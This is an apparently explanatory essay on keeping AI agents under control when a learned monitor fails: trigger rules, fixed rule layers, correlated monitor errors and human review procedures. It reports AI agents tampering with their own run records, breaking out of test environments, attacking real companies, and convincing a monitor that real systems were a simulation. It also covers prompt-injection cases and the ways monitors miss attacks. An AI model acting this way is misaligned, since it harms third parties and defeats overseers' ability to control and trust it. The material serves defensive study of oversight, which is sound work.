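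A check on the monitor has to cover every step up to and including the blocking of the action. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but an implementation error let the participant receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Checking only the classifier's score would not have revealed the error.

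A monitor also fails if some actions never reach it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that red-teaming exercises have found weaknesses of this kind. Heartbeats won't reveal a gap unless they pass through it. The developer can borrow from the axle counter and compare the number of actions the system carried out with the number of scores the monitor returned. The count of actions should come from the tools that carry them out, not from the system's own records. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with their own run records, though their reasoning made this plain.

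Passing every heartbeat says almost nothing about silent misses, because the test case is one that any working monitor would catch.

### When to stop trusting the monitor

The people running the monitor should write the trigger rules before they need them. A written rule is harder to set aside under pressure to keep the system running, which was part of the problem at Fort Totten.

Some results should end trust in a monitor the first time they occur, because a working monitor never produces them. Examples include an action without a score, an obvious heartbeat case that raises no alarm, and an alarm that blocks nothing.

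A real miss is harder to interpret. A single missed train makes a track circuit suspect, because a working circuit should never miss one. The monitor in the example misses five dangerous actions on a normal day, so finding one of them doesn't show that anything has changed. To find out whether the miss was bad luck or a blind spot, developers can test the monitor on 30 variants of the case. If its miss rate on them were the usual 5%, the chance of five or more misses would be under 2%. Developers should therefore no longer trust the monitor for that kind of action if it misses five or more. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, it would be better to stop first and run the variants afterwards.

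Detecting a gradual decline requires a statistical rule. Suppose the developer runs 100 fresh seeded cases every day and the monitor normally misses 5% of them. The table shows three possible triggers.

| Misses in a day that end trust | False triggers | Average time to notice a rise to 10% | Average time to notice a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10 a year | 1.8 days | 1 day |
| 13 or more | 1 in 22 months | 5 days | 1 day |
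| 16 or more | 1 in 74 years | 25 days | 1.1 days |

All three rules catch a large failure almost at once. They differ on the smaller failure, which in the example lets through five extra dangerous actions a day. About nine of these would get through before the strictest rule caught the failure, compared with 25 for the middle rule and 125 for the loosest. Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one would avoid nearly ten false triggers a year, but the monitor would miss 16 more dangerous actions each time it really declined this far. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed action does compared with a stop.

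The developer can improve on this by adding up results over a week. Suppose the developer stops trusting the monitor when it misses 53 or more of 700 cases. This rule would catch a rise in the miss rate to 10% in the first full week about 99% of the time, and would trigger falsely about once a decade. It works well alongside a daily limit of 16 misses, which catches sudden failures.

Stops can cause long delays. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. It could not resume most evaluation work until around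 the start of October.

There was a good reason for that stop. Ten false triggers a year, each stopping the system for a month, would keep it out of service for most of the year, and its operators would soon look for ways around the rule. If a trigger only slows the system, as a pilot slows trains on a branch line, the developer can use a much stricter trigger.

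## Putting fixed rules beneath a learned monitor

A silent miss can go on for days before a seeded case or an audit reveals it. Until then, only something other than the monitor can limit the damage. A layer of fixed rules can do that, because people write and review the rules, and the layer blocks forbidden actions whatever score the monitor gives. Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement to run software they cannot fully verify.

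### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001. His Simplex architecture pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with one that performs worse but is simple enough to trust. The complex controller runs until safety is at risk, then the system switches to the simple one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes this as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm and gain the features of the other.

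Sorting a list is a small example. A complicated program sorts the list quickly, and a short checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If either test fails, a slow program that everybody understands sorts the list again, so a fault in the complicated program can only waste time.

Aviation engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to the field, gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller performs a single predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

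The switching rule fits on one line. In simplified notation, *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives it as:

**u = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C; otherwise u = u_b**

Here x is the current state of the system, u_des is the command the complex controller outputs, and φ predicts the state one time step later. C is the set of safe states, and u_b is the backup's command.

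Most of the difficulty is in choosing C, which should contain only states from which the backup can still recover. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the check runs every tenth of a second. Stopping takes 10 metres, and the vehicle covers one metre between checks. At 11.5 metres from the wall, the complex controller may carry on, because 10.5 metres will be left at the next check. At that check, carrying on would leave only 9.5 metres, so the backup brakes and the vehicle stops half a metre short of the wall.

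Engineers now use the same design for controllers that learn, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

### Rules for AI agents

In Simplex, the part that decides when to switch is simple and trusted. A learned monitor is neither, so it cannot take that role. It belongs on the complex side with the AI system it watches, and the fixed rules go underneath both.

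An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or makes a payment. Each call has a tool name and a few definite values, such as a recipient and an amount, so a rule can check it without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Developers mostly use four kinds of rule:

- Permissions list the tools, files and accounts that the agent may use.
- Spending and rate limits cap what it can do in one call, an hour or a day.
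- Network isolation blocks connections to anything outside an approved set of computers.
- Required approvals hold certain actions until a person agrees.

*AgentSpec* (2025) offers a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent starts a financial transaction (the trigger) for more than a set amount (the condition), the user must confirm it (the response).

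Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Let K be 1 when the payee is on an approved list, L be 1 when the payment is no more than £1,000, and D be 1 when the day's total, including this payment, is no more than £5,000. With s as the monitor's score and t as its threshold:

**payment may run = K AND L AND D AND (s < t)**

This has the same form as the interlocking formula, with the learned monitor as one more condition. If the monitor starts passing everything, the other three conditions still apply, and the company can lose at most £5,000 a day, all of it to approved suppliers. A weakness that lasts 25 days, the average under the loosest trigger rule in the previous section, could cost up to £125,000. Under the strictest rule, which took 1.8 days, the maximum loss is £9,000. Halving the daily cap would reduce the maximum loss as much as detecting the failure twice as fast, and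 would probably be much easier.

D depends on a running total. The payment software has to keep that total somewhere the agent cannot write to, or the agent could reset it.

### Testing rules against planted instructions

Researchers usually test such rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working through a to-do list in an email. The agent has to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, but one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

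Progent compares every call with a list of permitted calls and blocks anything that doesn't match. The list includes posting to the user's Slack account but not sending email, so even if the agent follows the planted instruction, it can't email the contents of the inbox.

Nobody could write a separate list by hand for every possible request, so a language model drafts the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would permit any new calls. Changes that only narrow the list take effect at once, but expansions need approval.

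Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. They assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent, and the agent remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the initial list and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so most changes needed no review.

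Only the version with human review is fully a fixed rule layer. In the automatic version, exact logic enforces the list, but a language model selects what goes on it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the defence then depends on that model ignoring malicious instructions. Handwritten rules avoid this problem, but their guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete.

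*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes its rules from an organisation's written policy instead of the user's request. A language model translates the policy into candidate rules once, and a fixed program then checks them for defects. The finished gate checks calls without using a model. The three researchers work for a company and were testing their own system. They also ran the automatic version of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a different model from the one Shi and colleagues used.

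| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

All the attacks that got past Progent exploited requests that didn't name the recipient's account, such as paying a bill "like last month". A list drafted from such a request can't be used to tell the right account from the attacker's. NOMOS had a rule that money may go only to accounts the user named or accounts in the transaction history. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 attacked runs, and the gate refused it every time.

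The same rule also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill. When there was no attack, NOMOS reduced the share of tasks completed by about eight percentage points. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Yu and colleagues cite a similar reduction for CaMeL, which tracks what an agent may use each piece of data for. In CaMeL's main test, the agent completed 77% of tasks with it, compared with 84% without it.

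Rules can also catch ordinary mistakes. In simulated airline customer service, 66.3% of the changes an agent tried to make broke a clause of the airline's policy. With the gate in place, the figure was 2.6%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before. Both figures cover only the clauses the researchers had encoded.

### How much a simple second layer is worth

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much added reliability a designer can claim from a backup like this, which is probably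 but not certainly perfect.

Call the main system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails when needed. Let p_B be the chance that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one case in which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the whole system cannot fail. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
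3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its whole design. A's failure on one occasion doesn't make that fact any more or less likely, so the two chances multiply.

**P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B**

Suppose a learned monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions, and the rules beneath it have a 5% chance of containing a flaw. The upper bound on the chance that a dangerous action gets past both is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 instead of one in 100.

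This number averages over two possibilities, and a real system will be in one or the other. Either the rules are perfect and nothing they cover gets through, or they are flawed and up to 1% does. With 100 dangerous actions a day, there is a 95% chance of no misses and a 5% chance of up to one a day. If both layers miss even one action the rules cover, the rules are flawed. Littlewood and Rushby hold that one failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection and that the designer must then replace the whole channel.

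The bound also rests on some assumptions:

- The rules can block an action without the monitor's agreement.
- The dangerous actions in the monitor's test resemble the real ones. An attacker who can always beat the monitor raises p_A to 1, and the bound to 5%.
- "Perfect" refers to a definite kind of danger, such as a payment to an unapproved account. No set of rules is perfect against danger in general.
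- Nothing defeats both layers at once. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a single configuration error disables the monitor and the rules together, the bound triples to 0.0015.

The 5% is plausible only for a short list of rules. If each rule has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 4.9% for five rules, 13% for fourteen, and 63% for a hundred.

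### Two learned monitors

A developer could instead put a second learned monitor behind the first. If each misses 1% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000, which is better than the bound for the rules. But if the second monitor misses 60% of what the first misses, most of that benefit disappears.

| Behind a monitor that misses 1% | Dangerous actions that get past both, per 10,000 |
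|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| A second monitor, independent of the first | 1 |
| A second monitor that misses 60% of what the first misses | 60 |
| Fixed rules with a 5% chance of a flaw | At most 5, for dangers the rules cover |

The monitors do not have to influence each other for this to happen. Suppose that 59 out of every 60 dangerous actions are easy, and both monitors always catch them. The sixtieth is hard, and each monitor has a separate 60% chance of missing it. Each monitor then misses 0.6 ÷ 60 = 1% overall, and both miss 0.36 ÷ 60 = 0.6%. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula, in which m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of a miss on each particular case:

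**P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)**

The covariance term measures how strongly the two monitors tend to miss the same cases. Here it is 0.0059, about 60 times the product of the miss rates. Designers typically do not know its value and cannot easily estimate it.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, so multiplying two programs' failure rates doesn't reliably give the rate at which both fail. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the experiments also showed that using different versions can bring considerable benefits on average.

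Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated link. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

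Those figures are about models choosing the same wrong answer. A monitor can be wrong about a dangerous action only by passing it, so the relevant figure is how often two models fail on the same case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has some evidence on this. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on the remaining 1.6%, or about one in 62. If each model had independently got half of the questions wrong, all 15 would have failed on only about one in 33,000. A few of the questions that all 15 failed might have faulty answer keys, but many would have to be faulty to explain a gap that large.

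In the same study, a majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Developers who combine monitors should therefore probably let any one of them raise the alarm instead of taking a vote, and accept the extra false alarms.

Sha reached a related conclusion about software in general: a simple, reliable core matters more than how different the components are from each other. This is Foo's summary, from *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper.

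### What fixed rules cannot express

Rules work well for controlling where an agent acts, how much it does and who has exclusive access. They can limit which accounts an agent may pay and how many emails it may send in an hour, and stop it from changing a file while another agent has the right to do so. They are nearly useless against deceit and harmful content. An agent could email a false safety report to a permitted colleague, or add a back door to a file it may edit, without breaking any of these rules. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that affect only what the agent writes.

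This limits the overall benefit. Suppose that rules can describe 40% of dangerous actions, and that the monitor misses 1% of every kind. The combined bound is 0.4 × 0.0005 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0062. The overall miss rate falls from 1% to 0.62%, slightly worse than the 0.60% from adding the second monitor that misses 60% of what the first one misses. The stronger reason for having the rules is that the 40% may include the actions with the worst outcomes, such as emptying a bank account or deleting a database.

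A rule about where an agent can send things will sometimes block a harmful message by accident. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the attacker tried to smuggle out data in the memo field of a $0 transfer, and the gate refused it because the recipient was unknown. But the gate allowed payments to anyone in the transaction history. When a second model was the agent, it sent money to such payees on the attacker's instructions in 11 of 140 attacked runs. The payments totalled $41,250, including $40,000 in four equal instalments. A spending limit would have reduced the loss, but the gate didn't have one.

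A rule can also specify the wrong response. Littlewood and Rushby discuss American Airlines Flight 903, which stalled in 1997. Software on board treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and took it as a sign that a data connection had failed. When the aircraft did roll that fast, the software reset the connection, and the displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The rule worked as its designers intended, but resetting was not safe at that moment. Stopping an AI agent halfway through repairing a database could similarly leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

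In another of their cases, two engines on an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel in 2005, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, yet the system still rated it as the healthier of the two. A rule layer that acted only when the learned monitor reported a fault would have the same weakness, because a monitor can miss something without reporting a fault.

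The language model that writes the rules can also make plain mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one policy required the agent to authenticate a customer before taking any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it. This is a right-side failure, and somebody would notice it on the first call. Other rules never took effect because they relied on a value that the tool never receives. This is a wrong-side failure, and it could go unnoticed for as long as one in a track circuit. In an experiment without the defect checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

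### The isolated tests that were online

Network isolation is about as simple as a rule can be, and in 2026 it failed in several tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's first account. The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find hidden text on a fictional company's machines. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

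Anthropic began looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
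- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had deliberately left off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and nothing else was in place to block an attack as it happened. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, p_A was effectively 1, so safety depended entirely on the isolation being perfect, which it was not.

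Nothing enforced the statement in the prompt, so it could not substitute for a rule. It may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

A simple script on the test machine would probably have caught the error by trying to contact an outside server before each run and cancelling the run if it got a reply. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block every outside connection except the one to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Such a script would not have helped OpenAI, whose models got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. To find flaws of that kind, Anthropic asks partners to have the model try to break out before the evaluation, under close human supervision and without internet access.

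### When a second monitor helps

After the incidents, Anthropic ran several existing monitors on the records of the first three. The auto-mode classifier checks each action before it happens. The offline monitor reads the record afterwards, normally including the model's reasoning.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
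| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% | Flags the incident |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning | Flags about 50% | Not reported | Probably misses the incident |

The auto-mode classifier did badly on the internal model, perhaps because it was instructed not to block the normal steps of a hacking exercise. The offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated claim that the internet around it was a simulation. Each monitor largely missed one incident that the other caught, so together they would have caught all three.

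Once the isolation had failed, much of what Mythos 5 did, such as opening an email account and uploading a package, was ordinary work for software developers. Without a list of permitted sites, a fixed rule could hardly tell these steps from legitimate ones. A monitor that reads the whole record at least has a chance of telling them apart, and this is the best argument for making the second monitor a learned one.

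Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents on their own. But they flag any offensive hacking, so they would have blocked the exercises too. The company has since built monitors specifically to catch models leaving their test environments, and these reliably detect the behaviour in the incidents. This is encouraging, although the developers already knew what to look for when they built them.

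A second monitor can be the same model given different input. The offline monitor caught the Mythos 5 incident only when it wasn't shown the reasoning. It caught the internal model's incident only because that model wrote down that it had done harm. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would probably have flagged all three incidents, but only after the attacks had happened.

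## Putting people in charge when the monitor cannot be trusted

Fixed rules keep working when a learned monitor fails, but they cover only some kinds of danger. Once a trigger rule is met and the monitor is no longer trusted, people have to decide what the system may still do. They need a procedure written in advance, and pilot working suggests six steps for it.

Suppose a company's AI agents take 6,000 actions an hour for its customers, such as looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing replies. One day at 09:00, the monitor fails its daily run of seeded cases.

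### 1. Enter the safe state

The company must first stop the agents from doing anything that depended on the monitor. It has three main options:

- Halting everything at once interrupts even an agent that is in the middle of something harmful, and nobody has to work out which agents to trust.
- Letting agents finish their current tasks but start no new ones avoids half-finished work. It also lets a harmful task finish.
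- Letting agents read and draft, while staff send the replies and make the changes, keeps some service going. The agents must have no outside connection, or they could leak the records they read.

Halting is the best default for work that can wait. Whichever option the company chooses, it should withdraw the agents' access to their tools rather than tell them to stop, because an instruction would rely on unmonitored agents to obey it.

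Stopping an agent partway through a task may be unsafe, whereas a stationary train is nearly always safe. Suppose an agent has moved 60,000 of 100,000 customer records into a new database. If it halts there, each database will be missing some customers. The company could restore the old database from a copy, losing any changes made since the copy, or let the agent finish while an engineer watches. The decision is easier if the agent works in transactions, which are batches that either complete or are fully undone. With batches of 1,000 and software that checks both databases during the move, a halt undoes at most one batch and customers notice nothing.

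Halting can also harm people who depend on the service. Let d be the number of dangerous actions an hour that would get through without the monitor, and h the harm each one does. Let u be the number of people an hour who would lose the service, and k the harm to each. On average, halting is the less harmful choice if:

**d × h > u × k**

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the background example, 6,000 actions an hour include 0.6 dangerous ones. If a halt leaves 300 people an hour without an answer, it is worthwhile only when one dangerous action does more than 500 times as much harm as one missing answer. A dangerous action could easily do that much more harm at an online shop, where a late refund does little harm, but it might not at a service that takes urgent medical messages. Halting becomes more worthwhile if an attacker learns that the monitor is off, because d could then rise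 sharply.

A service that cannot halt needs a fallback other than its agents, such as an older, simpler program or staff who can handle the most urgent messages. The company has to keep these ready, because it cannot recruit night staff at short notice.

### 2. Find out what passed unseen

A signaller has somebody examine the line before normal running resumes. The company likewise has to examine what its agents did after the monitor was last known to work. If the monitor passed its seeded cases at 09:00 the day before, the company has 144,000 actions to examine. At three minutes per action, five reviewers working around the clock would need 60 days.

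The company therefore has to sort the actions first. Suppose 90% only read something, 9% made changes that staff can reverse, and 1% did something irreversible, such as sending money or an email. Five reviewers could check the 1,440 irreversible actions in about 14 hours. They should start with any that have not fully taken effect, such as payments the bank has yet to settle. A different monitor can roughly rank the remaining actions by how suspicious they look.

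Searching back one day may not be enough. A seeded test shows when the monitor stopped catching familiar dangers, but if the problem is a blind spot, it has probably existed since the monitor's last update, and the search has to go back that far.

Agents may also have left things behind, as a train can leave wagons on a branch line. These might include a scheduled job, a new password, a changed permission, or instructions in a file that another agent will read. Before any agent starts work again, somebody should list them and cancel any that nobody can explain.

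Reviewers who are checking past actions cannot approve new ones. If customers can wait, it makes sense to put all five reviewers on past actions for the first day. A service that people depend on may have to split the reviewers between the two tasks.

### 3. Name one person with authority

Unlike a pilot, who can be in only one place, an approval button can be open on twenty screens at once, so the company has to create a single approval key that the tools check before every action. It also has to cancel that key before giving a new one to the next person. Otherwise a manager who wants the service back could switch on the agents while somebody else is still tracing what the agents did.

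An engineer on call can take charge fastest and knows how to stop the agents. A member of the safety team is under less pressure to restart them. A refunds manager is most likely to notice that a refund looks wrong.

Some evidence favours the refunds manager. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. Advanced Python programmers found and fixed 57.1% of these defects and beginners 16.7%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result suggests choosing somebody who knows the work, with an engineer to advise them.

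Whoever takes charge must be free to refuse. At Fort Totten, the pressure to keep trains moving discouraged technicians from shutting down a suspect circuit. A refunds manager whose bonus depends on prompt refunds faces similar pressure, so someone outside the refunds team should appoint whoever takes charge.

### 4. Admit a limited class of actions, one at a time

If each review takes three minutes, the work needed to keep up normal traffic is:

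**6,000 actions an hour × 3 minutes = 18,000 minutes = 300 hours of review every hour**

The company would need 300 reviewers on duty at once to approve all of its normal traffic. Five reviewers can approve 100 actions an hour, or 1.7% of that traffic. Keeping five reviewers on duty day and night takes 24 people working 35 hours a week.

A branch line loses little capacity when it uses a pilot, but the company loses more than 98% of its capacity, so the procedure can keep only a small, carefully chosen part of the service running.

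*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages: some rules block dangerous actions outright, others allow low-risk ones, and people decide on whatever is left. When the monitor is off, the company should allow much less automatically. It might sort its traffic like this:

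| Class of action | Requests an hour | Likely harm from a bad one | While the monitor is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show customers their own orders | 5,000 | Customer sees someone else's order | Allow, if a fixed rule checks the account |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card | 80 | Company loses £50 | People approve each one |
| Refund more than £50 | 40 | Company loses more | Wait |
| Change bank details | 60 | Thief receives later refunds | Block |
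| Write a reply in free text | 820 | Customer acts on false advice | Staff write the urgent ones |

The reviewers can handle 100 requests an hour, and the small refunds take up 80 of those. If the company opened the larger refunds too, 120 requests would arrive each hour and the queue would grow by 20. After eight hours, a new request would wait more than an hour and a half.

The company should write and test this list in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who set four permission rules beforehand with others who approved actions as they came up. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went further than they should).

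One person cannot do 100 three-minute reviews an hour. If five reviewers did the checking, a person in charge who had to release every action would have 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to form a second opinion. It would be better to divide the customers into five groups and give each reviewer sole authority over one, much as a railway appoints a pilot on each side of an obstruction. The person in charge would decide which classes of action to open, and could close all five groups at once.

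Within each group, one action should finish before the next begins. Otherwise, two agents might each request a refund for the same order, and both requests would look correct.

### 5. Record each action

Each record should include what the reviewer saw, what they approved and what happened next, taken from the tools' own logs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out. Each approval should therefore cover only the exact recipient, amount and file that the reviewer saw, and the tools should refuse the action if any of these change.

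Software can do all of this without taking up reviewers' time. The company could also require reviewers to write briefly what they expect an action to do before approving it. If that adds 20 seconds to each review, five reviewers can approve 90 actions an hour instead of 100. The delay is worthwhile for irreversible actions, because a reviewer who cannot describe an action's effect should refuse it.

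### 6. Restore the monitor only after proof

Only the person in charge should end the procedure, and a repair to the monitor is not enough reason to do so. The repaired monitor must first catch new examples of the kind of danger it missed, and the developers must not have used those examples to make the repair. If it catches all of 60 such examples, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate for that kind of danger below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

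A good monitor can fail this test through bad luck. One with a true miss rate of 1% on such cases would catch all 60 only 55% of the time. Allowing one miss in 95 cases gives about the same upper bound on the miss rate, and that monitor would pass about 75% of the time.

The monitor must also repeat its standard seeded cases, because a repair for one kind of danger can make it worse at detecting another. It can then score the actions that reviewers are handling, without blocking any. This would show whether the monitor raises too many false alarms, but it would provide little evidence about misses, because few of the 100 actions an hour would be dangerous.

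The company can then reopen everything at once or in stages. If the repair has failed and nobody notices for a day, 144,000 actions will run under a faulty monitor if everything has reopened, but only 14,400 if a tenth has. Reopening in stages means losing more service, but it fits the advice in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to relax approval requirements only when agents have demonstrated reliability.

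### How well people review agents' actions

The capacity sum is useful only if a person's review is worth having. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it is. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Anthropic's coding agent in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's learned classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

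The testers also caught few of the classifier's mistakes. It passed 116 of the commands, and they caught six of those, or about 5%. They became less careful as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who handles 20 requests an hour would reach 50 in two and a half hours.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify changing its default setting. The testers had no stake in the code, and nobody had asked them to look for danger. Reviewers who know the monitor has failed might do much better.

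The product already requires the user to approve actions by hand if the classifier blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session. This fallback helps when the classifier blocks too much, but it does not start when the classifier silently lets through an action it should have blocked.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each group of 20 a different screen. The last column below is calculated as if every decision took the median time.

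| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time | Capacity of five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds | 1,104 an hour |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds | 769 an hour |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds | 466 an hour |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds | 542 an hour |

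Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and five reviewers could handle only 9% of the company's traffic. Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests, which would probably make them less alert.

Many products still show users very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, approval was automatic. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear, for example by asking permission to run a script without showing what the script would do.

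Approving a whole plan may make better use of people's time than approving every step, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let users do this. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

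More time helps reviewers, but they cannot easily tell when they need it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, including the time spent getting the agent to write the code. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence four or five out of five 79% of the time. At 10.8 minutes per action, five reviewers would handle about 28 actions an hour, or 0.5% of the company's traffic.

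A visible failure made them more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests mixing fake dangerous requests in with the real ones fairly often. If every tenth request were fake, five reviewers could approve 90 real actions an hour.

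Sending people more to review can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action, r, falls with the number of reviews already done, n:

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Here C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but only half by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. When the simulated system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. Turan assumed the shape of the decline. Anthropic's testers did get worse with practice, but they started at 17%, far below the simulated reviewer's 100%.

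In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well, as Bainbridge had warned about automation generally. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills.

### Keeping the failed monitor's scores out of sight

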